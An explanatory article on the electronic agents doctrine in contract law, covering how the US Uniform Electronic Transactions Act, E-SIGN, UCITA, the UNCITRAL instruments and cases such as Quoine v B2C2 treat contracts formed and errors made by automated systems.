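# The electronic agents doctrine: how contract law treats automated systems as tools

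## Contracts made by machines: the legal problem before 1999

The electronic agents doctrine is a group of rules in commercial law under which a contract can be valid even though a computer program made it and no person reviewed it. The name comes from the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which uses "electronic agent" for a program or other automated means that starts or answers a transaction without human review. The name is slightly unfortunate because an agent in law is normally a person who acts for someone else, whereas the official commentary on the Act describes the program as a tool of whoever uses it. The commentary on the 2005 UN convention on electronic contracting also treats the program as a tool.

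A deal made by a program raises three questions that are easily confused: whether a contract exists, whose act it was, and who must pay if someone suffers a loss. Attribution is the legal step of treating the program's output as the act of a particular person. Liability, the duty to perform, compensate or bear a loss, comes afterwards and depends on other rules. In the 1980s and 1990s, even whether a contract existed was uncertain because of the rules on how contracts form.

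### How a contract forms

*Can Computers Make Contracts?* (Allen and Widdison, 1996) sets out the classical requirements for a contract, drawing on both American and English law. A contract needs at least two parties. They must agree, intend the agreement to be legally binding, and each give or promise something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration.

Courts usually test for agreement by looking for an offer and an acceptance. An offer shows, by words or conduct, a willingness to be bound if the other party accepts, and is definite enough that a simple "yes" would complete the deal. An acceptance is an assent that matches the offer. An advertisement or shop display is normally not an offer, because it only invites customers to make one.

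Intention matters at each step, but courts judge it by what a party's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable observer, not by private reservations. This is why a signature normally binds people who never read what they signed. In ordinary commercial dealings, courts also presume that the parties meant to create legal obligations, and anyone who argues otherwise bears a heavy burden of proof.

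Electronic data interchange (EDI) fitted this scheme badly. In EDI, one firm's computer sends business data to another's in a standard format. Suppose a grocery chain's computer tracks its stock of coffee. At three in the morning, the count falls below 200 cases, and the computer sends an order for 500 to a supplier's computer, which checks the warehouse, confirms the order and schedules a delivery.

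The outward signs of a contract are present, but no human being decided to make this particular deal. Allen and Widdison saw three possible answers to whose intention the supplier's confirmation expresses, all of them awkward. If the intention is the computer's alone, the parties have not agreed, since a computer cannot be a party. If it is the supplier's, the supplier must have intended a sale it knew nothing about. The third answer is that it is the supplier's intention as stored in the program, which is believable for a fixed reordering rule but much less so for a program that works out its own terms. Judging intention from outward conduct does not remove the difficulty, because someone must first decide whether the computer's message counts as a person's conduct.

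Businesses worked around the doubt by signing paper agreements. According to Wittie and Winn (2000), in *Electronic Records and Signatures under the Federal E-SIGN Legislation and the UETA*, US companies had adopted EDI on a large scale nearly twenty years earlier, and those with stable trading partners signed conventional agreements to govern the messages between them. Even then, it was unclear whether such an agreement satisfied the Statute of Frauds, which requires certain contracts to be in writing. Firms that had never dealt with each other were worse off, because signing a paper agreement before each first purchase would have cost too much. The internet made such purchases far more common.

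### Tool, agent or person

Lawmakers could classify the program in three ways, and the choice matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the grocery chain's program has instructions to order no more than 500 cases but orders 50,000.

If the program is a tool, its output is the chain's own statement. A tool has no authority to exceed, so the extra 49,500 cases are like a typing error in a letter. The order binds the chain unless contract law would release a person who had made the same error. The defence of unilateral mistake, where only one party was mistaken, sometimes releases such a person, but only under strict conditions. The chain's case is much stronger if the supplier knew, or should have known, that the figure was wrong.

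Under agency law, the outcome would instead depend on the authority that one person, the agent, has to act for another, the principal, and bind the principal to outsiders. The agent has actual authority to do what the principal has permitted. Beyond that, the principal may still be bound by apparent authority, which arises when an outsider reasonably believes, from the principal's own conduct, that the agent had permission. The chain could therefore reply that it authorised 500 cases, and the supplier would have to point to something the chain did that made 50,000 look authorised. If the supplier failed, it could ordinarily pursue a human agent who had overstepped, but a program has no money, so the supplier would bear the loss.

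The remaining possibility is to make the program a legal person. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights, owe duties, own property and be sued in one's own name. Corporations have it, and the law gives a limited version to ships so that people with claims arising from a ship's business can have the ship arrested. A program with legal personality could serve as the chain's agent, with the results just described, or it could be the buyer itself. If it were the buyer, the program would owe the price of the 50,000 cases, and the supplier could collect only from assets someone had placed in the program's name.

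### How courts managed without a statute

Machines were selling things long before EDI, and judges had stretched the ordinary rules somewhat to cover them. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (decided in 1970, reported in 1971), the England and Wales Court of Appeal considered an automatic car park in London. Francis Thornton drove up to the unattended entrance in 1964. A light turned from red to green, a machine pushed out a ticket, and Thornton drove in. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions displayed on the premises, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries to customers. When Thornton returned for the car, he was severely injured in an accident. The trial judge put half the blame on the company and awarded him a little over £3,637. On appeal the company accepted its share of the fault but relied on the condition.

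The company lost. Lord Denning reasoned that the older cases about railway and cloakroom tickets assumed a clerk to whom a dissatisfied customer could, at least in theory, hand the ticket back, which is impossible with a machine. In his analysis, the owner makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready for business, and the customer accepts by putting in money or, in this case, by driving up to the light. Any new terms on the ticket arrive after the contract has formed. He concluded that even if the machine were treated as "a booking clerk in disguise", the company would still lose because it had given too little notice of the condition.

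The other two judges agreed that notice was lacking but left open when the contract formed, so only Lord Denning treated the machine as a standing offer. Still, neither side disputed that there was a contract, although no employee had seen Thornton arrive. The company had expressed its intention beforehand, by posting its charges and installing the machine. It was liable for negligence, and the contract mattered only because the company hoped it excluded that liability.

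In an American case closer to EDI, the computer produced a document that the company did not want to be bound by. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit considered a car insurance policy that had lapsed in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, Bockhorst had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for the premium and told the insurer's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the check without mentioning the accident or the time the payment arrived. The insurer's computer, which had not been given either fact, issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m., about 44 minutes before the accident.

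State Farm argued that the notice was the unavoidable product of a machine and so could not be a waiver, which requires the intentional surrender of a known right. The Tenth Circuit disagreed, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." Several employees senior to the local agent had known the facts by October 6, four days before the company mailed the notice, and a person had left out the missing information.

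The result is consistent with the tool view, but the reasoning depends on one human who knew about the accident, without which there could be no waiver, and another who made the error. The judges also assumed that a computer operates only on the information and directions that its programmers supply, which was a fair description of an insurer's billing system in 1969. An earlier commentator had read the decision as recognising the computer as an agent able to bind its principal. Allen and Widdison read it closely and found no such recognition, since the court had traced every relevant decision to people.

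### Allen and Widdison on programs that learn

Allen and Widdison, who taught law at the University of Durham, wanted to know what would happen once that assumption about programmers failed. They imagined a merchant whose computer sells widgets. When a new customer asks the price, the computer calculates one with a formula it developed from its own experience. It then accepts the order, dispatches the goods and debits the customer's account, and the merchant never learns of the sale.

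One response was to keep the existing law and require a human intention behind each offer and acceptance. This works for the coffee order because the chain chose the threshold and the quantity, so the program carries out its intention much as a vending machine carries out its owner's. The merchant could even be said to make a standing promise to supply anyone who orders from its computer. But strict doctrine would deny that deals made by a program that rewrites its own instructions are contracts. Allen and Widdison thought this made no commercial sense, because whether a sale was enforceable would depend on how the seller's software worked, which the customer might be unable to see and which might matter to neither side.

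Allen and Widdison saw more merit in the tool view, which requires no change to contract doctrine, puts the risk on the party that chose to use the machine, and encourages that party to program and supervise it properly. But they called it "unnecessarily harsh", because a program that can produce a vast range of messages will sometimes produce one that its user would never have approved, and the other party may be better placed to notice. In their example, a vending machine takes the price of one drink and drops two, and the buyer cannot seriously claim that the seller has decided to halve its prices. They argued that courts leave themselves no room to adjust the result if they pretend that the computer never acts autonomously.

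That last step is unjustified, because treating a message as the user's own leaves the user no worse off than someone who wrote it personally, and a person who writes an obvious misprint already has some protection. The vending machine customer also loses under the tool view, because no reasonable customer would read the second drink as an offer. Allen and Widdison conceded that unexpected obligations could arise under any of the solutions they compared. The harder case is a price that is bad for the merchant but not obviously absurd. A court applying the doctrine of mistake has to ask what the merchant wrongly believed, but the merchant had no belief about the sale at all. This will happen more often as programs make more decisions on their own.

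Allen and Widdison carefully considered the most radical option, legal personality for computers. They set aside the argument that a self-conscious machine might deserve rights, since the people who needed protection here were the traders. They took more seriously the idea that the law tends to recognise as persons entities that people already deal with as actors, as it did with business corporations. People say that a chess computer plays chess, and they might come to say that a trading computer makes deals, particularly if it showed something like a trading strategy.

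Treating a computer as a legal person raised practical problems. It is hard to say what the person would be when the hardware and software are in several places and have different owners. A public register could solve this by linking each computer to a name, a signature and a responsible human being, but registers cost money. Incorporating a company also costs money, but it brings limited liability and continuity, and Allen and Widdison saw no comparable gain from registering a computer. Traders willing to go to that trouble could sign an interchange agreement instead.

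They thought the courts' most likely route was to relax the requirement of intention. A trader who makes a computer available for dealing has a general intention to be bound by the deals it produces, and that would be enough. They compared this with signing an unread contract, but admitted that the comparison is imperfect because the signer at least knows that a contract is being made, and the trader may not. The main justification for binding the trader is reciprocity, since someone who takes the benefit of promises obtained through a computer should accept the burdens too. In the longer term, they expected growing pressure to recognise autonomous computers as persons.

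### The 1996 Model Law

Lawmakers began addressing the problem without waiting for the courts. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 1996) published a Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template that countries could enact with or without changes. Article 11 allows parties to make offers and acceptances by electronic message. In the accompanying Guide to Enactment, UNCITRAL explained that the provision was needed partly because computers were generating such messages "without immediate human intervention", which raised doubts about the parties' intent.

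Article 13(2)(b) attributes a message to the originator, as between the originator and the recipient, if it came from an information system that the originator, or someone acting on the originator's behalf, had programmed to operate automatically. Nobody needs to have read the message or known about it. The overnight coffee order and the order for 50,000 cases are therefore both the grocery chain's messages.

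The Guide says the Model Law should not be read as making a computer the subject of rights and obligations. It treats an automatic message as originating from the legal entity on whose behalf the computer is operated. UNCITRAL left any questions of agency to rules outside the Model Law. The Article's wording differs slightly from the Guide's, using "programmed" instead of "operated". The difference hardly mattered when firms commissioned their own ordering systems, but a company that licenses a finished product from a developer plainly operates it and has not obviously had it programmed on its behalf.

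The Article did not go beyond attribution. Its purpose, UNCITRAL wrote, "is not to assign responsibility". Early drafts left the legal consequences of an attributed message to national law, but the drafters thought it unnecessary to say so in the text and moved the point to the Guide. The Article does address transmission errors, but an order for 50,000 cases of coffee that arrives exactly as the chain's computer sent it contains no such error, so whether the chain must pay depends on the contract law of the country concerned. *Despatches from the Front* (Winn and Pullen, 1999) records that the drafters of the US Act of 1999 reviewed the Model Law, among other texts, at the start of their work, and that they too chose to disturb the underlying law as little as possible.

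## The US rule: the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law. When the states want the same rule, they often rely on a uniform act, a statute that a central body drafts and each legislature can pass with or without changes. The Uniform Law Commission, called the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1999, drafts these acts. According to the Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026), its members are more than 300 lawyers, judges and law professors appointed by the states, the District of Columbia and two territories. A committee prepares each draft, the whole Commission debates it, and at least twenty states must vote for it at an annual meeting before it goes to the legislatures.

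The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)* in July 1999. Illinois became the 49th state to adopt it on June 25, 2021, according to DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021), leaving New York as the only state that had not. The District of Columbia has also adopted it. States can alter the wording, but the Massachusetts General Court changed the central section on automated contracts, which it enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, only by adding the word "shall".

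Only the numbered sections are meant to become law. The Conference also published a prefatory note and a comment on each section, which courts consult but do not have to follow. The idea that a program is a tool appears only in the comments.

### When the Act applies

In the Act's prefatory note, the drafters wrote that it is "NOT a general contracting statute" and that it leaves the substantive rules of contract alone. Its basic rule, in section 7, is that a contract cannot be denied effect solely because the parties used an electronic record to form it. The Act covers business, consumer and government transactions, including sales and leases of goods. It excludes wills and, apart from sales and leases, most of the subjects in the Uniform Commercial Code, the uniform act that governs much of American commerce.

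Section 5(b) limits the Act to parties who have each agreed to deal electronically. They need not sign anything, because a court can infer agreement from the circumstances, including their conduct. In one hypothetical example from the comments, Automaker and its supplier sign a trading partner agreement of the kind that EDI users already relied on. In another, a customer agrees to deal electronically with Bookseller.com by placing an order. A consent clause in the fine print of a paper form is unlikely to be enough if the buyer has never dealt with the seller electronically.

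Inferring agreement to deal electronically from the parties' conduct helped firms buying from each other for the first time, which paper agreements had served worst. A party that has dealt electronically once can still refuse to do so next time, and it cannot waive that right by agreement.

### The definitions

To count as an electronic agent under section 2, a program must be "used independently", meaning that it acts or responds at least partly without a person checking or stepping in, so even a very simple reordering script qualifies. The word "used" also implies that someone uses the program.

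An automated transaction is one in which no individual reviews the acts or records of one or both parties "in the ordinary course". A transaction would probably still meet this definition if an employee made an occasional spot check.

"Person" covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, government agencies and "any other legal or commercial entity". Computer programs are not on the list, and a program could fit the last category only if another law had already made it a legal entity. The Act defines a transaction as occurring between two or more persons, so the parties to an automated contract are always the people or organisations behind the programs.

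In the comments' main example, when Automaker's computer receives information within pre-programmed parameters, it sends an order to the supplier's computer. The supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment because the order falls within its own parameters. Each program is an electronic agent, the transaction is fully automated, and the two companies are the parties. If a supplier's employee reviews and accepts the order instead, only Automaker's side is automated, but the whole transaction still meets the definition of an automated transaction.

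### Formation

Section 14 addresses the doubt that troubled lawyers in the 1990s by providing that electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. The order between Automaker and its supplier can therefore be a contract even though nobody at either company knows about it.

The drafters wrote in their comment that the section "negates any claim that lack of human intent" at the moment of formation prevents a contract. Intention is still required, but in their account it "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This is close to the general intention that Allen and Widdison expected courts to accept. Automaker's intention therefore lies in its decisions to set up the ordering program and keep it running.

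That explanation works best when the same company programs the system and uses it. In *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the law firm Proskauer pointed out that a developer might program a purchasing tool to favour a particular merchant, even when its prices are not the best for the user. The programming then reflects the developer's intention and the use reflects the customer's, and the comment does not explain which intention counts.

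The section also covers a person who deals with a program. A contract can form when the person takes an action they are free to refuse and have reason to know will cause the program to complete the deal. In an example from the comments, a website visitor sees a notice that the site's information is for personal use only, clicks "I agree" and downloads it. The visitor is bound by that limit. If the site had let the visitor in anonymously, without any sign of assent to a condition, there might be no legal relationship.

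Section 14 provides only that a contract "may be formed" in these ways, so a court must still find an offer and an acceptance under the ordinary rules. Its last paragraph also leaves the terms of the contract to other law. If the supplier's computer had replied to Automaker with a different price, section 14 would not determine whether the reply was an acceptance or a counter-offer.

### Attribution

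Section 9 covers whose act the order was. An electronic record is "attributable to a person if it was the act of the person", and a party can prove this in any way, for example by showing that a security procedure traced the message to that person's business. Read alone, the attribution rule is nearly circular. If Automaker denied that an order it never saw was its act, the wording of section 9 would not prove it wrong.

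Under the National Conference's comments, a person's actions include those of human agents and those of "an electronic agent, i.e., the tool, of the person". According to the comment on the definition of "electronic agent", whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, "since the tool has no independent volition of its own". On this view, the supplier has to show only that the order came from Automaker's program, not that Automaker authorised that particular order.

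The comment on section 9 gives three examples of a record that is attributable to a person: the person types his or her name on an emailed purchase order, an employee types the person's name "pursuant to authority", or the person's computer issues an order after receiving inventory information "within particular parameters". The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from ascribing the record to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine". The "or" leaves unclear which company the record is attributable to if one supplies the program and another operates it, a gap much like the one between the UN Model Law of 1996 and its Guide.

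The grocery chain whose program orders 50,000 cases of coffee instead of 500 has only a weak argument that the program, like an employee without authority, did not bind it. The chain could point out that the computer in the third example is working as it should, but the comments' general statement about tools has no exception for malfunctions. Under the comment on section 10, the law of mistake applies to mistakes by an electronic agent, which would make little sense if a mistaken order were not the user's order in the first place.

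Attributing an electronic record to a person does not settle what that person owes. Under section 9(b), the effect of an attributed record depends on the context, any agreement between the parties and other law. The drafters were blunter in the prefatory note, writing that the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine". No section of the Act contains this line, though people often quote it as the rule. In the same note, the drafters described attribution as left to law outside the Act. The line is best read as a summary of what normally happens when a program works properly.

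### Errors

Section 10 concerns changes and errors that occur "in a transmission between parties". In the comments' example, a change occurs if a buyer orders 100 widgets but the buyer's own computer system turns this into 1,000, and an error occurs if the buyer means to order 100 but types 1,000 and sends the order before noticing.

If the parties have agreed on a security procedure to catch such problems and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of the faulty record. This applies only if the procedure would have caught the problem had both followed it. Suppose a buyer and seller have agreed that the seller's computer will send back every quantity for confirmation. The buyer's system garbles an order, and the seller's computer ships 1,000 widgets without sending the number back. The buyer can avoid the effect of the order if it followed its part of the procedure. This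 rule does not help the buyer if the seller did send the number back and the buyer's system failed to check it.

Individuals have a separate protection when they make an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. A buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website can withdraw if the site gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error and if the buyer also:

- promptly tells the seller, on learning of the error, that it happened and that he or she did not intend to be bound;
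- takes reasonable steps to return the goods or, if the seller so instructs, to destroy them; and
- has not used the goods or received any benefit or value from them.

A seller can easily avoid this risk by showing a confirmation screen with the details of the order. The buyer then has a chance to correct the error, so the special right to withdraw no longer applies. The drafters wanted this rule to encourage businesses to build in safeguards. A seller cannot remove the right through its terms and conditions.

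The condition about benefits prevents a customer who buys access to information by mistake from withdrawing. The drafters treated mere access as a benefit because the customer cannot undo having seen the information. They took the same view of things whose value changes before the customer can return them. The right to withdraw is therefore much more useful to someone who has ordered too many widgets than to someone who has bought the wrong market report.

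None of this protects the user of an electronic agent against that agent's own mistakes, which the drafters called "system errors". Unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that applies, the result depends on the general law of mistake. The opening words of section 10 do not cover a program's decision on the wrong quantity, because that error occurs before any transmission starts. However, the drafters wrote in the comments that the law of mistake covers such cases too, and section 3(d) preserves other substantive law in any event.

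For the law of mistake, the drafters relied on the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under its section 153, a party that alone was mistaken can escape the contract only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract and made the exchange materially worse for that party, and only if the party did not bear the risk of the mistake. It must also show either that enforcement would be unconscionable or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A supplier that has received weekly orders for 500 cases probably has reason to know that something is wrong with an order for 50,000, but a buyer that ordered 700 by mistake would find it much harder to escape the contract.

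### Two related statutes

Congress passed its own Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) in June 2000. Under section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code chapter of the same name, a contract in interstate or foreign commerce cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN defines an electronic agent almost exactly as the 1999 Act does, but specifies that the absence of human review is judged at the time of the action or response. A program that sends orders without review is therefore still an electronic agent if an employee reads through them that evening.

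Unlike the 1999 Act, E-SIGN makes attribution an express condition of its protection, but it contains no test for when an action is legally attributable. It also preserves existing rules about rights and obligations, apart from requirements that a contract be written, signed or on paper, so courts must look to state law to apply the condition. In practice, the condition adds little to the 1999 Act, in which section 14 refers to the electronic agents "of the parties" and section 9 attributes a record to a person if it was that person's act. E-SIGN also lacks the 1999 Act's official comment about tools, which could help a court decide whether the condition is met.

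E-SIGN also lets a state that enacts the uniform text of the 1999 Act apply that Act instead of the federal rules. The federal provision therefore matters most in New York, which has its own Electronic Signatures and Records Act instead. According to Proskauer, the New York statute neither provides for nor prohibits electronic agents, and a court there might fill the gap with E-SIGN or look to the 1999 Act and its comments for guidance.

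The *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*, another of the Conference's projects, is stricter than the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. It governs deals in computer information, such as software licences and access to online databases. Few states adopted it, but Virginia did. Under the Code of Virginia's *Legal recognition of electronic record and authentication; use of electronic agents* (2000), a person who uses an electronic agent that he has selected "is bound by the operations of the electronic agent", even if no individual knew of them. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Commercial Law § 22-107* contains the same rule.

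Here the statute itself binds the user, whereas in the 1999 Act that idea appears only in the prefatory note. "Selected" is also a better word than "programmed" for a company that licenses a finished product, because the company chose the program even if it wrote none of it. However, when two electronic agents form a contract, the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000) allows a court to grant "appropriate relief" if their operations resulted from fraud, "electronic mistake, or the like". The court can therefore look directly at what went wrong in the software, without having to identify a mistaken human belief first.

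Virginia has both acts. The Code of Virginia's *Automated transactions* reproduces the rule from section 14 of the 1999 Act. If the grocery chain were based there, its program would come under the 1999 Act when it ordered coffee and under the other statute when it bought software licences. If the program ordered 50,000 licences instead of 500, that other statute would expressly bind the chain to the order, though a court could grant relief. If it made the same error with coffee, a court would have to apply the rules on attribution and then the law of mistake.

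The direct rule also exists outside computer information. FindLaw's *Connecticut General Statutes Title 42A* binds a person who uses an electronic agent in connection with a lease to the agent's operations, whether or not anyone reviewed them. Lawmakers could write an express rule when they wanted one, and its absence from the 1999 Act is consistent with the drafters' policy of leaving as much as possible to existing law.

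### Programs that act autonomously

The drafters wrote that the Act assumes an electronic agent can perform only within "the technical strictures of its preset programming". But they thought it conceivable that, within the Act's useful life, programs would be able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they quoted Allen and Widdison on computers that learn from experience and modify their own instructions. If that happened, they wrote, courts "may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly" to recognise the new abilities.

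This invitation is hard to interpret. The definition in section 2 does not mention preset programming, and a program that has learned its own rules can still be "used independently" without human review, so the existing wording already covers it. If the drafters meant that a court could treat an autonomous program differently from an ordinary one, they did not explain how. They might have had a different rule of attribution in mind, but section 9 covers attribution, and they invited courts to adapt only the definition.

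Recent commentators have generally assumed that the definition covers modern systems. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *From Chatbot to Checkout*, treats the Act as applying to AI tools that make purchases for consumers. Proskauer writes, slightly more cautiously, that such tools "arguably qualify". If they do, section 14 allows them to form contracts. But the drafters held users responsible on the ground that electronic agents have no independent volition, and that reason may not fit these tools as well as it fit older systems.

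Courts have given little guidance on section 14. A web search turns up statutes and commentary but no decision applying it, although a specialist case database might contain one. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), Professor Hoffman observed that courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technologies one case at a time. This requires disputes to reach a judge, but many disputes about automated orders probably end with a refund or are too small to justify a lawsuit.

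The Act's text also shows little sign of changing soon. None of the committees that the Uniform Law Commission announced in February 2026 concerns the 1999 Act; they deal with subjects such as deed fraud and the ownership of pets after a divorce. The Commission's *Study Committees* page lists a group on artificial intelligence, but that group studies state governments' use of AI.

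## The international rules: the UN Convention of 2005 and the Model Law of 2024

When a grocery chain buys coffee from an exporter in another country, the two countries' laws may differ on how to treat an order that no person reviewed. The United Nations has adopted two texts to reduce such differences. The Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005) is a treaty and binds the states that join it. The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), like the Model Law of 1996, is only a template for national legislation. UNCITRAL prepared all three.

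### Which contracts the Convention covers

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention in November 2005, and it came into force in March 2013. It applies to electronic communications about a contract between parties whose places of business are in different states, even if those states have not joined it. As UNCITRAL explains, a court first uses its own choice-of-law rules to decide which country's law governs the contract, and the Convention applies if that country has joined it. The parties can also choose the Convention, exclude it or vary its terms.

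Under Article 2, as printed in UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), the Convention does not cover contracts for personal, family or household purposes. It also excludes trades on regulated exchanges, foreign exchange transactions and payments between banks. These exclusions are large because automated contracting is widespread in consumer transactions and in trading financial instruments, as UNCITRAL (2025) acknowledged in the guide to the 2024 Model Law.

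The Convention has 21 parties, according to UNCITRAL's status list. They include Singapore, Russia and the Philippines. Thailand, El Salvador and Iran joined in 2025. China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia signed it but have not ratified it. The United States, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union are not parties. The Convention's influence extends somewhat beyond its parties, because more than 30 states had copied its main provisions into their own law by the time the Model Law appeared.

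### Formation and input errors

Article 12 covers contracts formed when an "automated message system" interacts with a person or another such system. The term covers much the same programs as "electronic agent" in the US Act. A court may not refuse to enforce the contract "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in the system's individual actions or in the resulting contract. If the exporter's computer accepts the chain's order overnight, the chain cannot get out of the contract merely because no person reviewed the transaction. Article 12 removes only that objection, so the chain can still argue that the messages did not amount to an offer and an acceptance, or that it made a mistake.

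Under Article 11, a proposal on a website that anyone can visit is only an invitation to make offers, unless it clearly shows an intention to be bound. This applies even if the site processes orders automatically. Lord Denning had treated the car park's machine as a standing offer, and some writers wanted a similar rule for interactive websites. UNCITRAL rejected the idea because a seller with limited stock might have to fill orders from an unlimited number of buyers. On a typical website, therefore, the customer makes the offer and the seller's system accepts or refuses it.

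Article 14 gives a person who makes an input error in dealing with another party's automated system a right to withdraw the faulty part of the message. Section 10 of the US Act gives a similar right under similar conditions, but does not limit it to the faulty part. Because the Convention excludes consumer contracts, Article 14 mostly helps people buying for a business. It does not cover errors caused by a malfunction in the message system, though UNCITRAL recognised that these also occur.

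### Attribution in the explanatory note

Article 12 has no rule for deciding whose act an automated message is. The Convention defines the "originator" of a communication as the party by whom, or on whose behalf, it was sent or generated, but this definition helps only if one already knows whom the system was acting for.

In the explanatory note, UNCITRAL filled the gap by repeating its 1996 position that an automatic message originates from the legal entity for which the system operates, and that the computer itself acquires no rights or obligations.

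In the note, UNCITRAL also considered the analogy between an automated message system and a sales agent inappropriate. It wrote that general principles of agency law, such as those that limit liability when an agent behaves faultily, could not apply to the operation of such systems. The grocery chain therefore cannot argue that its program exceeded its authority. UNCITRAL does leave "questions relevant to agency" to other law, which is consistent with its position if those questions concern people, for example whether the manager who ran the program had authority to act for the chain.

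The explanatory note carries less weight than the articles. UNCITRAL's *Legal aspects of electronic commerce* (2006) reports that the Commission asked its secretariat to prepare explanatory notes when it approved the final draft, so a state that joins the Convention accepts only the articles. A court that ignored the note might still reach the same result through national law, particularly in a country that has enacted the attribution rule of the 1996 Model Law.

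The note is also less certain about future systems. Like the US drafters, UNCITRAL assumed that systems perform only within their preset programming and foresaw that this might change, but did not say what should happen then. It also wrote that the person for whom a computer was programmed should "ultimately be responsible" for its messages. "Responsible" could mean that the message is that person's act or that the person must bear the cost of it, a difference that matters when a program makes a terrible bargain.

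### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known decision on such a contract is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The Singapore Court of Appeal applied the common law of mistake rather than the Convention, because the complaint was about the price, not the lack of human review.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly placing orders to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost single-handedly. The software normally worked out its prices from the best orders on the exchange. Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders to work from.

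In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its market-making program. The program could no longer collect prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software calculated from the few remaining orders that their collateral no longer covered their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

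That price was B2C2's fallback. On April 19 B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether in 13 trades for 3,092.517116 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate of around 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website under which it could cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". The Singapore Court of Appeal found no contract term that entitled Quoine to do so, and the exchange's main terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine therefore also argued unilateral mistake, claiming that the two customers would never knowingly have paid such a price.

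In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about its terms and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of it and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted and when.

Four of the five judges asked whether the programmer, Boonen, had written the software when he knew or ought to have known that the other side would accept such an offer only by mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They considered his state of mind from the programming until the contract formed, so a programmer who discovers an error while the software is still running cannot simply let it continue.

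Boonen had no such knowledge, so the defence failed. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken only in assuming that the exchange would work properly, whereas the defence required a mistake about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, with damages left for a later hearing, but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the law had to adapt to trading in which no human is present to notice an absurd price. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought when the trades took place. Mance would have decided for Quoine because such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

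The majority's test works reasonably well for B2C2's software because it was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. In the court's words, it "will do just what it was programmed to do". Boonen had decided in advance how it would respond to an empty market, so the court had a human decision to examine.

If a program calculates its own prices, its programmer will rarely know which offers it will make, let alone that someone will accept a particular one only by mistake. The test would then almost always protect the program's user. It also assumes that the programmer is closely connected to the company using the program. Boonen was a director of B2C2, but if B2C2 had licensed its software, the programmer would have worked for a developer that might know nothing about the trading.

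Mance's approach avoids both problems because it does not depend on how the software works or who wrote it. But it has a court treat a company as having realised something that none of its people realised, and do so with hindsight, which makes trades less final. This seems acceptable when the price is 250 times the market rate. It would be much harder to say what a reasonable trader would have thought of a price that was wrong by a fifth.

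### The Model Law of 2024

UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to states that December. UNCITRAL (2026) describes it as updating and supplementing the Convention's provisions on automated contracting. The Model Law uses the term "automated system", which expressly includes systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner". The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to imply that a system has a will of its own.

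Article 5 of the Model Law repeats the rule in Article 12 of the Convention and extends it to individual actions during the life of a contract, such as an insurer's system rejecting a claim. The Model Law is not limited to international contracts or to dealings between businesses, though consumer protection law and financial regulation continue to apply.

Article 7 supplies the attribution rule that the Convention lacks. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. They might have agreed on it in a framework contract or by joining a trading platform whose rules include one. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". This wording avoids the difficulty with the word "programmed" in the 1996 Model Law and suits a company that trades through someone else's platform.

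In the guide, UNCITRAL explained that the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. The relevant factors may include:

- who deployed the system;
- who controlled the action and the limits within which the system operated;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract; and
- trade usages and the parties' established practices.

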